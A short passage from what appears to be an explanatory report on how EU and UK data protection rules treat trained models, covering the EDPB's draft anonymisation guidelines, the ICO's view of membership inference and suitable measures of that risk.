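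Under the draft, the same data can also be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). A model might then be anonymous for a customer who can only query it, but not for the hospital that holds the training records. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

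The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regards membership inference as a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data, according to the *Critical Review*. Dodd and colleagues consider the true positive rate at a low false positive rate a suitable measure under both the ICO's guidance and the GDPR, because it measures how many people an attacker can identify with confidence. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets no thresholds for memorization, reconstruction or membership inference.
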